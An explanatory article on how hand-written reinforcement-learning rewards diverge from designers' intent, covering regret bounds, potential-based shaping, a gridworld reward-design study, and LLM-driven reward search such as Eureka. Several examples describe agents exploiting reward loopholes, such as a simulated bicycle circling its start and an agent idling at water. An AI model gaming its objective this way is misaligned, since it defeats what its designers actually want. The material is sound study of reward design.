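# How far a hand-written reward function is from the behaviour its designer wants, and how to choose between candidate rewards

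## What it means for a reward function to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. The scores come from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. For a board game, the rule is easy to write because it can give one point for a win and nothing otherwise. Tasks such as driving a car or carrying parcels around a building have no such ready-made rule, so a designer has to write one. The agent then learns whatever behaviour scores highest under that rule. If that behaviour is not what the designer wanted, the reward function is wrong. The size of the error has an exact value, but a designer can rarely compute it directly.

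The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on comparing reward functions, build it from six parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, one run of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards with later ones weighted down:

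return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now, and an agent that receives 1 on every step forever has a return of 1/(1−γ) = 100. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so we compare policies by expected return. A policy with the highest expected return is optimal.

The specified reward is the function the designer wrote and the agent trains on, while the intended reward is the function that would rank behaviours as the designer, or whoever else has a stake, ranks them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar distinction: the true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, but the agent does not know it and optimises a proxy instead. The proxy can be handwritten or can come from a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of trajectories,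 so learning a reward from data does not remove the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

A reward function can rank single outcomes correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a vehicle that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for standing still and −50 for a crash. These rewards put the three outcomes in the right order. But a policy that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. It therefore ranks above standing still, even though no sane person would ride in a car that crashes that often.

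### A delivery robot

For example, a robot might deliver parcels in an office building whose manager thinks one breakage cancels out ten deliveries. The intended reward is the number of deliveries minus 10 for each breakage, but the engineer who sets up the training writes a reward that subtracts only 1 for each breakage. Rewards are added up over one day without discounting, and the robot has two possible policies.

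| Policy | Deliveries | Breakages | Specified return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Fast | 12 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Training on the specified reward leads to the fast policy, which earns 11 under that reward, compared with 8 for the alternative. Under the intended reward, the fast policy earns 2 and the best policy earns 8, so the loss is 6. This loss is called regret. It is the intended return of the policy that is best for the intended reward, minus the intended return of the policy that is best for the specified reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes regret as the usual way to evaluate learned rewards when researchers know the true reward.

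The size of the mistake in the formula is a poor guide to the regret. The two policies tie at a penalty of 4, since 12 − 4 = 8. An engineer who wrote 5, half the intended figure, would therefore lose nothing, while one who wrote 3 would lose the full 6.

The regret depends on the building as well as the reward formula. Suppose the same robot, with the same specified reward, works in a building with narrower corridors, where the fast policy breaks three things a day. The fast policy's specified return falls to 9, still above the careful policy's 8, but its intended return falls to −18, so the regret is 26. In a building so cramped that the fast policy breaks five things a day, its specified return is 7, which is below the careful policy's. The regret is then zero, and an engineer who tested the robot only in that building would find nothing wrong with the reward.

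### A first bound on regret

Regret is hard to compute because the intended reward is usually not available as a formula, but it can still be bounded if the two rewards are close. If they differ by at most e on every transition, the first step adds at most e to the gap between any policy's returns under the two rewards, the second at most γe, the third at most γ²e, and so on, so the total gap is at most e/(1−γ).

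Regret compares two policies, so the argument uses this gap twice. Let A be the best policy for the intended reward and B the best for the specified reward. Then:

- intended return of A ≤ specified return of A + e/(1−γ), by the gap just derived;
- specified return of A ≤ specified return of B, because B is the best policy for the specified reward;
- specified return of B ≤ intended return of B + e/(1−γ), by the same gap again.

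Chaining the three lines gives a regret of at most 2e/(1−γ).

The result is a special case of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. The lemma also covers errors in the transition probabilities. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the standard bound is loose for transition errors and derived the tightest possible one. When only the reward differs, their bound reduces to e/(1−γ), so the standard bound was already tight for reward errors. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) still uses the same reward term in a lemma that supports one of its proofs.

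If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. An error of e = 0.01 then caps the regret at 2, which is a useful guarantee. An error of 0.1 caps it at 20, and an error of 0.5 caps it at 100, which rules out nothing. Changing the discount factor would not help, because the bound is always 2e times the highest possible return, 1/(1−γ).

No lower cap holds without further assumptions. For example, suppose an agent must choose once between two endless loops. The specified reward pays 0.5 per step on either loop, while the intended reward pays 0.51 on the first and 0.49 on the second. Both loops have a specified return of 50, so training may settle on the second, even though its intended return is 49 and the first loop's is 51. The regret is then 2, which equals the cap.

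For the delivery robot, the bound is too loose to be useful. The two rewards differ by 9 on a breakage, so with γ = 0.99 the formula gives 1,800. If each step brings at most one delivery or one breakage, intended rewards run from −10 to 1, and the largest possible gap between two returns is only 1,100. The bound is loose because the formula treats the transition with the largest reward difference as if it happened on every step. *Approximate Planning*, a set of course notes on reinforcement learning theory, shows that with the same transition probabilities, the gap between a policy's two returns is exactly the sum of the reward differences on each transition, weighted by how often the policy makes that transition. These frequencies make up the policy's visitation distribution. The careful policy never breaks anything, so both its returns are 8. The fast policy breaks one thing, so its returns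 are 11 and 2, a difference of 9. An error on a transition that no sensible policy makes therefore has no effect on any sensible policy's return.

By the same accounting, an error on a few transitions can be ruinous if a bad policy makes those transitions often. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a test of this in three small, randomly generated decision processes. In each, the researchers picked a poor policy and added a bonus to the three transitions it made most often. They set the bonus so that the best policy under the altered reward would land in the bottom quarter by true return. The resulting policies came out at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles. These results confirm that a reward can be correct on every transition but three and still lead to a bad policy. They don't measure how often such failures occur in practice, because the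 researchers built these rewards to fail.

### Why the raw difference misleads

The bound's second weakness is that e, the largest difference between two rewards, can be larger for a harmless reward than for a harmful one. Doubling the manager's intended reward, so that a delivery earns 2 and a breakage loses 20, doesn't change any decision. The careful policy still scores higher, with 16 to the fast policy's 4. But on a breakage the doubled reward differs from the intended one by 10, while the engineer's faulty reward differs by only 9.

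Two reward functions can also be numerically close but rank policies in opposite order. Suppose the intended reward is scaled down a thousandfold, to 0.001 per delivery and −0.01 per breakage. Flipping the signs changes each value by at most 0.02 but reverses the ranking of every pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing the ordering of policies, and that a tiny reward can be arbitrarily close to its own negative.

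This is all consistent with the bound, which is in the units of the intended reward. With the shrunken reward, choosing the fast policy loses only 0.006, but that is the entire difference between doing the job well and doing it badly. A usable measure of closeness has to remove the scale first, as the published reward distances do.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. In a discounted task that never ends, it has no effect on the ranking of policies, because every policy collects the same extra amount. But Knox points out that the shift is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, which excludes ordinary tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or fails. For example, if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to each reward gives the agent +1 for every step it stays away from the goal.

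### Why people write rewards by hand

For many tasks, the most faithful reward is a direct measure of success. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical form of such a task metric as 1 upon success and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, so a robot that must cross a building before it receives any reward can wander for a very long time with nothing to learn from. Designers therefore write a dense reward, which gives the robot feedback on many steps along the way. They mostly find it by trial and error, the method that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed in the paper had used for their latest reward.

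Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises against this, holding that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Knox's slides illustrate why with a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time and should reach a goal cell as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step until the goal works because the return is the negative of the time taken. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other fails, although it seems more helpful to a learner, because the agent can collect unlimited reward by stepping back and forth without ever arriving. A reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other removes this loophole, but it fails if someone moves the goal or if the designer has misjudged which steps lead there.

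Instead of writing a reward by hand, a designer can infer it from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task well. Often there are none, or they cost too much to collect. Even good demonstrations don't identify a single reward function because, as Gleave and colleagues note, many different reward functions can lead to the same demonstrations. Knox concedes that learning from long-term reward is harder to use, but argues that a well-formulated reward can take an agent well beyond anything people can demonstrate.

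Another advantage of a written reward is that people can read it. The building's manager can object to "minus 1 per breakage" and have the engineer change it to minus 10. A network fitted to a thousand human judgements has no such line to change. Knox also recommends choosing rewards whose return means something by itself, such as the time to reach a goal or the probability of winning a game.

Gleave and colleagues are less hopeful about writing rewards by hand. They think most real tasks have rewards that are difficult or impossible to specify as a procedure, and they cite a robot that must put a peg in a hole using only camera images. This objection is strong when what matters is hard to measure, but weaker for the delivery robot, whose engineer could easily count deliveries and breakages and got the weight wrong.

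### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Adding extra reward to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, shows how shaping can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle on a short track. Each move, forward or backward, earns −1. The goal is four moves from the start, and reaching it earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every forward move short of the goal. Those moves now earn 2 and backward moves still earn −1, so riding forward and back earns a total of 1 each time. Without discounting, the bicycle earns more by repeating this forever than by finishing.

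Something very similar happened in a real experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm, whose 1998 paper Klassen quotes, rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The repair is to charge for backward moves exactly what forward moves earned. Give each state s a score Φ(s), the potential, and add to each transition the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

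F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps the added terms, each with its own discount, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As the run grows longer, the first term shrinks towards zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The other term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen notes that this preserves nearly optimal policies as well as the best one, which matters because training seldom finds the best one.

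With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions on the bicycle track, and 9 for the goal, forward moves still earn 2 but backward moves now lose 4. A there-and-back trip therefore loses 2, as it did before any shaping. The direct ride to the goal rises from 97 to 106, and every other route to the goal gains the same 9. In tasks that end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish when a run stops early, so designers usually give end states a potential of zero. A potential of 9 works on the bicycle track because there is only one end state and no discounting.

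If the potential Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the agent no longer needs to look ahead at all. Klassen suggests approximating that value, for example by the distance left to the goal, and Ng and colleagues report substantial cuts in learning time from potentials of this kind. They also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: any change to a reward other than potential-based shaping and positive scaling may produce a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

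Skalse and colleagues show that, in a known environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential-based shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward among an action's possible next states while keeping its average the same (for example, giving 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, instead of 1 every time). Two rewards that look very different can therefore be equivalent. Gleave and colleagues give an example in a three-by-three gridworld, where a sparse reward and a dense reward are equivalent even though they differ on every transition.

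### Telling a wrong reward from a failure to learn

When a trained robot misbehaves, the reward may be wrong, or the learning algorithm may have failed to maximise a good one. Designers usually judge a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues describe how a good reward can fail this test if training goes badly, and how a bad one can pass if it happens to produce the desired behaviour in the test environment, as the engineer's did in the cramped building.

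*Approximate Planning* contains an inequality that, applied to reward errors, bounds the total loss in intended return by the sum of two terms, one for errors in the reward and one for errors in optimisation. The first is twice the largest gap, over all policies, between a policy's specified and intended returns. The second is how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable specified return. If training succeeds completely, the second term is zero and any loss comes from the reward. When the reward is right, the first term is zero, but training can still fall short. For example, a robot trained on the intended reward that gets stuck at five deliveries and no breakages loses 3 compared with the careful policy, and editing the reward won't fix that.

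The two errors can also hide each other. Suppose a weak algorithm trains on the engineer's reward and settles for the careful policy because it never discovers the fast one. It has failed as an optimiser, since its specified return is 8 where 11 was possible, but the manager is happy because the intended return is also 8. When the engineer installs a better algorithm, the specified return rises from 8 to 11 and the intended return falls from 8 to 2. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) notes that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. It also warns of a related problem in shaping, where a bonus visibly speeds up learning but lowers, unnoticed, the best performance the agent can reach.

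A designer who already has one acceptable policy can compare its score under the specified reward with the trained policy's score. If the acceptable policy scores higher, the training algorithm has failed to maximise the reward. If the trained policy scores at least as high but people judge its behaviour worse, the specified reward fails to rank the two correctly, and more training will not help.

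## Trial and error in a gridworld, by hand and by automated search

Trial and error needs no demonstrations, but it needs either a task metric or someone who can recognise good behaviour. Of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 18 said they had judged their latest reward by watching the agent after training, 15 by plotting a performance metric, and 12 by watching the agent during training. Only two had scored example trajectories, which does not require training an agent.

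Their answers also show how easily practitioners can confuse a wrong reward with a failure to learn. When performance levelled off too low, thirteen had changed the reward and eleven had changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues studied trial and error more closely in Hungry Thirsty, a task small enough to solve exactly, which they adapted from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The board has 4×4 or 6×6 cells, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the cells. A run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. It keeps hunger away for only one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but thirst comes back with probability 0.1 on each later step.

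The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Thirst affects it only because a thirsty agent can't eat. The best policy is therefore to go and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go and eat.

A reward for this task is a list of four numbers, which apply in order when the agent is hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and neither hungry nor thirsty. The task metric written this way is [0, 0, 1, 1]. An agent can learn from this sparse reward, but many algorithms learn faster if the designer also rewards the agent for not being thirsty or penalises it for being hungry.

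### The best reward depends on the learner

In their first experiment, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. Removing rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each for 2,000 runs using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return from every action in every state. Each reward's score was the task metric summed over all of training, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour. A score of 100,000 means an average of 50 fed steps per run.

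They then changed one setting, repeated the training and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a τ of 0.11. Leaving ties aside, the highest of these values, 0.12, means the two rankings agree on 56% of pairs of rewards, compared with 50% expected by chance.

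Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten agents per reward give only a rough score. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most extreme cases with 1,000 more agents each, and the differences remained. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] scored about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. The repeats confirm that large reversals happen, but they covered too few rewards to show how much of the overall disagreement is real.

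The discount factor is also an awkward setting to vary because it changes the agent's objective as well as how it learns. At 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.2% of the same reward now, so ignoring distant food may maximize the agent's discounted return. The comparison between learning rates doesn't have this problem, and its correlation is just as low.

A second experiment compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, DDQN, A2C and PPO. Training the networks takes minutes per agent, so the researchers used only 107 rewards, all written by experts in the study described below. The correlations (τ) between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, with the highest between PPO and A2C. With so few rewards, τ varies by about 0.07 by chance, so most of these correlations are too imprecise to distinguish no agreement from mild agreement.

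One of the 107, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further trials, the DDQN average fell to about 139,000 and the A2C average rose to about 15,000. The gap shrank but remained very large. Some shrinkage is expected when the most extreme case is picked from a long list.

### Reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call this dependence on the learner reward overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data well and new data badly. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if there is some other reward r₂ for which both of these hold:

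- in D₁, agents trained on r₁ score higher on the task metric than agents trained on r₂;
- on average over a wider range of contexts D, agents trained on r₁ score lower.

Two rewards from the learning-rate experiment show how this works. The scores are rounded averages over 1,000 trials.

| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 54,000 | 76,000 |
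| [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] | 87,000 | 77,000 | 82,000 |

If these two learning rates make up the whole range, the first reward is overfit to the rate of 0.05, because it does better than the second at that rate but worse on average.

The first reward nevertheless specifies the task correctly. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and shifted down by 0.05, and the shift is harmless because every run lasts 200 steps and so loses the same total. The reward has the same best policy as the metric, so its regret is zero. Overfitting is therefore a different fault from misspecification, since a reward can describe the task perfectly and still work well for only some learners. A reward that describes the task badly might also train well in one set-up.

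The same reward also transferred well between discount factors. It was the best of the 5,196 at 0.99. In the longer trials, it roughly matched the reward that had come first at 0.5 and beat the one that had come first at 0.8. The plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 rewards with both PPO and A2C. In this gridworld at least, staying close to the metric worked well.

Overfitting also undermines comparisons between algorithms. If performance drops when a researcher removes one component of an algorithm, the component may have been useful, or the researcher may have tuned the reward while it was in place. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one to define the task and one as a setting of the learning algorithm, so that changing the second never changes what counts as success.

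### Thirty experts write a reward

In the main study, 30 people had an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. They came from four US research universities and had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a thorough course in it. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, five were master's students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud as they worked. They could see the task metric, their reward's return and a map of where the agent spent its time. The ten best performers received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on the 6×6 board, so the rest used the 4×4 one.

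The researchers checked whether each submitted reward described the task correctly without training an agent on it. They used value iteration, a planning method that computes a nearly optimal policy directly, and scored that policy on the task metric. A reward was valid if its best policy did as well as the best policy for the metric itself. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the positions would change from one agent to the next, so more than half of them had written a reward that fails on part of the task.

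The researchers also checked for overfitting by training new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an abandoned reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure. For example, participant P20 tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

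This test is looser than the formal definition. It leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant chose, so it doesn't show that the submitted reward did better than the abandoned one with them. It also counts a win with any one of three algorithms, and an abandoned reward needs only four extra fed steps per run to win. When the researchers required an abandoned reward to win on average over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. That is still a lot for a task in which nobody needed to shape the reward. Every available algorithm could learn from the metric, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway.

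### Scoring states instead of adding up rewards

Most participants (83%) decided how good each of the four states was and wrote down numbers in that order, which was the main cause of the invalid rewards. Only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would be in each state.

Participant P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], and its best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

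Some rough arithmetic shows why. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 a step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the small board. The walk there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, but the agent arrives before its thirst returns only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the time. If it does, it can eat for about ten steps on average, which earns 10. Then it gets thirsty and has to walk back hungry, losing about 9. A successful trip therefore earns roughly 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, less than half of what the agent earns by staying at the water. On the other 61% of trips, it turns back without eating.

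The vehicle with rewards of 10, 0 and −50 had the same flaw. The flaw is also easy to miss in testing, because the reward the agent gives up by making the trip depends on the distance. Participant P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], was valid with food and water in adjacent corners. With them in opposite corners, its best policy also left the agent hungry beside the water. It seems that designers who know rewards accumulate can still make this mistake if they don't calculate the totals. P23 had pointed out during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but then submitted a reward with 0.5 in that place.

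These results come from one toy domain, and most of the participants were students with an hour to work. People who work on a reward for months may well catch more mistakes. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to set, and Hungry Thirsty comes with an agreed task metric. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a metric is often hard to specify. They think their results support treating a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants. A 2025 study of how practitioners select rewards uses the same gridworld.

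### Eureka automates the procedure

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole cycle of writing a reward, training on it and editing it. As part of its motivation, the paper cites Booth and colleagues' survey for the claims that 92% of respondents used trial and error and that 89% had suboptimal rewards. The survey's published answers don't support the 89% figure. Four of the 24 respondents reported no suboptimal behaviour, so the share can't exceed 83%.

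Eureka uses GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, to write rewards as short Python programs. The model receives a description of the task in words and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the reward can refer to, such as the position of a fingertip. The search then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards.
2. For each candidate that runs without errors, the system trains one agent with PPO.
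3. The task metric scores each trained agent, and the candidate with the highest score wins the round.
4. GPT-4 receives the winning program, together with a summary of how the metric and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new candidates.

After five rounds, the system keeps the best reward found so far. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs. The summary in step 4 replaces work that practitioners do by eye. For example, if one part of the reward hardly changes during training, the instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. When the researchers replaced the summary with the metric's score alone, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

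The tests of Eureka covered 29 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole to opening a bottle with two hands, each with a reward written by researchers in the field. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or beat them on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to count ties as wins.

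The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 means doing no better than training on the task metric directly and 1 means matching the human reward. A few tasks had very high scores, such as 11.98 for one Eureka reward on opening a cabinet, so the researchers capped each score at 3 before averaging.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Earlier researchers had tuned the PPO settings to make the human rewards work well, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage and is the kind of dependence Booth and colleagues warned about. But Eureka could pick from hundreds of candidates using the same metric as the final comparison, while each task had only one human reward. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, so one lucky run could not produce the reported score. A lucky run could still decide which candidate survived a round, because each candidate was trained only once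 during the search.

Eureka can also start from a human reward. On a task where two hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, the human reward led to success 11% of the time, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. Participant P25 fits this description, because they considered the right four states but gave them rewards that produced the wrong policy.

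Eureka chooses between rewards using only the task metric, so it doesn't select for anything the metric leaves out. For a simulated humanoid, the metric is forward speed. In a separate test, people described in plain language what they disliked about the way the humanoid ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward from those comments alone. The resulting agent ran a little slower but more steadily. A large majority of 20 people who had not worked on the project preferred this agent to Eureka's fastest one when they compared videos of the two.

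### What a weak correlation says about error

Ma and colleagues also tested whether Eureka was just rewriting the human rewards in different code. They took all the transitions from a training run on a Eureka reward, calculated the Eureka reward and the human reward for each one, and measured the Pearson correlation between them. This is 1 if the two rewards rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. Most correlations were weak, and they got weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, including −0.26 for a reward that beat the human one at turning an object in a robot hand and −0.30 for the cabinet reward with the score of 11.98. They conclude that Eureka can find design principles that go against human intuition.

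This is reasonable evidence of novelty but almost no evidence of error. The delivery robot, which carries one parcel at a time, could get a reward of 1 for each delivery or for each pick-up. If it can put a parcel down only at its destination, the two undiscounted totals differ by at most 1 over a day. The pick-up reward is the delivery reward with potential-based shaping, where the potential is 1 while the robot carries a parcel. But the robot never gets both rewards on the same step. If a fifth of all steps are pick-ups and a fifth are deliveries, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.25, about the same as for the robot-hand reward.

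Two rewards can also correlate perfectly when one of them is seriously wrong. The careful policy's day has eight deliveries and no breakages. The engineer's reward and the manager's agree on every step of that day, so their correlation is 1, even though training on the engineer's reward leads to a regret of 6. The correlation depends on which transitions are in the data, and Ma and colleagues used the ones an agent happened to encounter while learning from the Eureka reward.

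The human reward is also just another specified reward. If a candidate differs from it and scores better on the task metric, either the human reward describes the task less well or it is harder for PPO to learn from, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

Reading the programs is more informative. In the cabinet reward, one term grows exponentially as the drawer opens. It is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 when the task counts as solved, while neither of the other two terms ever exceeds 1. So the reward comes almost entirely from what the metric measures, which may explain its success better than any new design principle.

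The robot-hand reward appears to contain a bug. One term is meant to encourage the fingertips to stay close to the object, but it gives about 0.37 for a fingertip just inside the distance limit and the full 1 for one outside it, because the formula multiplies the distance by zero beyond the limit. A separate penalty of 0.5 for straying partly offsets this. Another Eureka program for the same hand adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks towards zero as the object spins faster. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after that change.

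The search selects rewards only by how well the agents perform, so these rewards could win without anyone noticing their oddities, and a reward's readability helps only if someone reads it. Both bugs could matter if someone reused the rewards with a different algorithm or a different hand, because the agent might then learn to exploit faulty incentives that it didn't exploit in this PPO run.

### How later systems choose

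Eureka wastes computing by training every candidate reward for the same length of time, including those that are clearly failing. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice like that of a gambler facing several slot machines, who tries each one enough to learn what it pays and then plays the best. Each candidate reward gets its own agent. At every stage, the algorithm uses the scores so far to pick one agent, trains it a little further and scores it on the task metric. For a fixed amount of training, ORSO found rewards that performed 56% better on average than those from Eureka-style selection. It also matched expert-written rewards with up to eight times less computing.

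A reward that does well early in training may stall later. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method wastes little training on poor candidates, but the proof assumes that the best candidate is ahead at every stage, so it doesn't cover a slow starter that overtakes an early leader. Booth and colleagues' score, which adds up performance over all of training, also favours rewards that start fast.

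Eureka revises only the winner of the last round, so it can get stuck on a reward that has little room for improvement. *RF-Agent* (2026) instead stores the candidates in a tree, with each revision branching off the reward it came from. It picks a promising branch, trains an agent on a new revision and passes the result back up the tree to guide its next choice. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. *MLREF* (2026) compares *RF-Agent* with Eureka, giving each 80 training runs. *MLREF*'s own method builds rewards from reusable modules, runs three complete searches and keeps the reward from the best one.

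Other systems change the information used to choose between rewards. Eureka gives the language model only numbers about each part of the reward. *RDA* (2026) uses GPT-5, which can also process images, to examine what the trained agent did, work out why it failed and check which parts of the task it completed. This is much closer to what most of the surveyed practitioners did, and it could catch faults that a score would not show, such as an ugly but fast run.

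In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language model writes several analysis programs that each rank the candidate rewards in their own way, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Voting could be useful where no one has a good task metric, and the method's designers expect a consensus to be more robust than a single program's ranking. That robustness depends on the programs making different mistakes, which is doubtful if the same language model wrote them all.

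*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) goes furthest in removing the fixed rule for choosing between candidates. In its Eureka-style baseline, GPT-6 Astra receives the training statistics and task results, compares the candidates itself and decides how to write the next ones. The search has only two rounds of two candidates, so that every method in the comparison gets the same amount of training. Anyone with the scores can check Eureka's choice, but GPT-6 Astra bases its choice on more than the scores, so checking it requires judging the candidates again.

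## Checking hand-written rewards for automated driving

Eureka and its successors train an agent for every candidate reward. A designer can find some faults much more easily by working out on paper what a few imagined outcomes would score. Knox and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, published as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that its authors could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues closer to the car industry. They arbitrarily picked ten to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a run, so they contacted the other nine papers' authors and reconstructed the missing details.

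They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
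| Wrong order | The reward ranks two outcomes the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour because it pays | One mild case |
| Missing attribute | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
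| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as a crash penalty and a charge for repairs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the wheel, and a bonus for overtaking. The behaviour these terms encourage often goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies to a driver who moves over to avoid someone swerving. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the rest of the reward or offered the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping gives.

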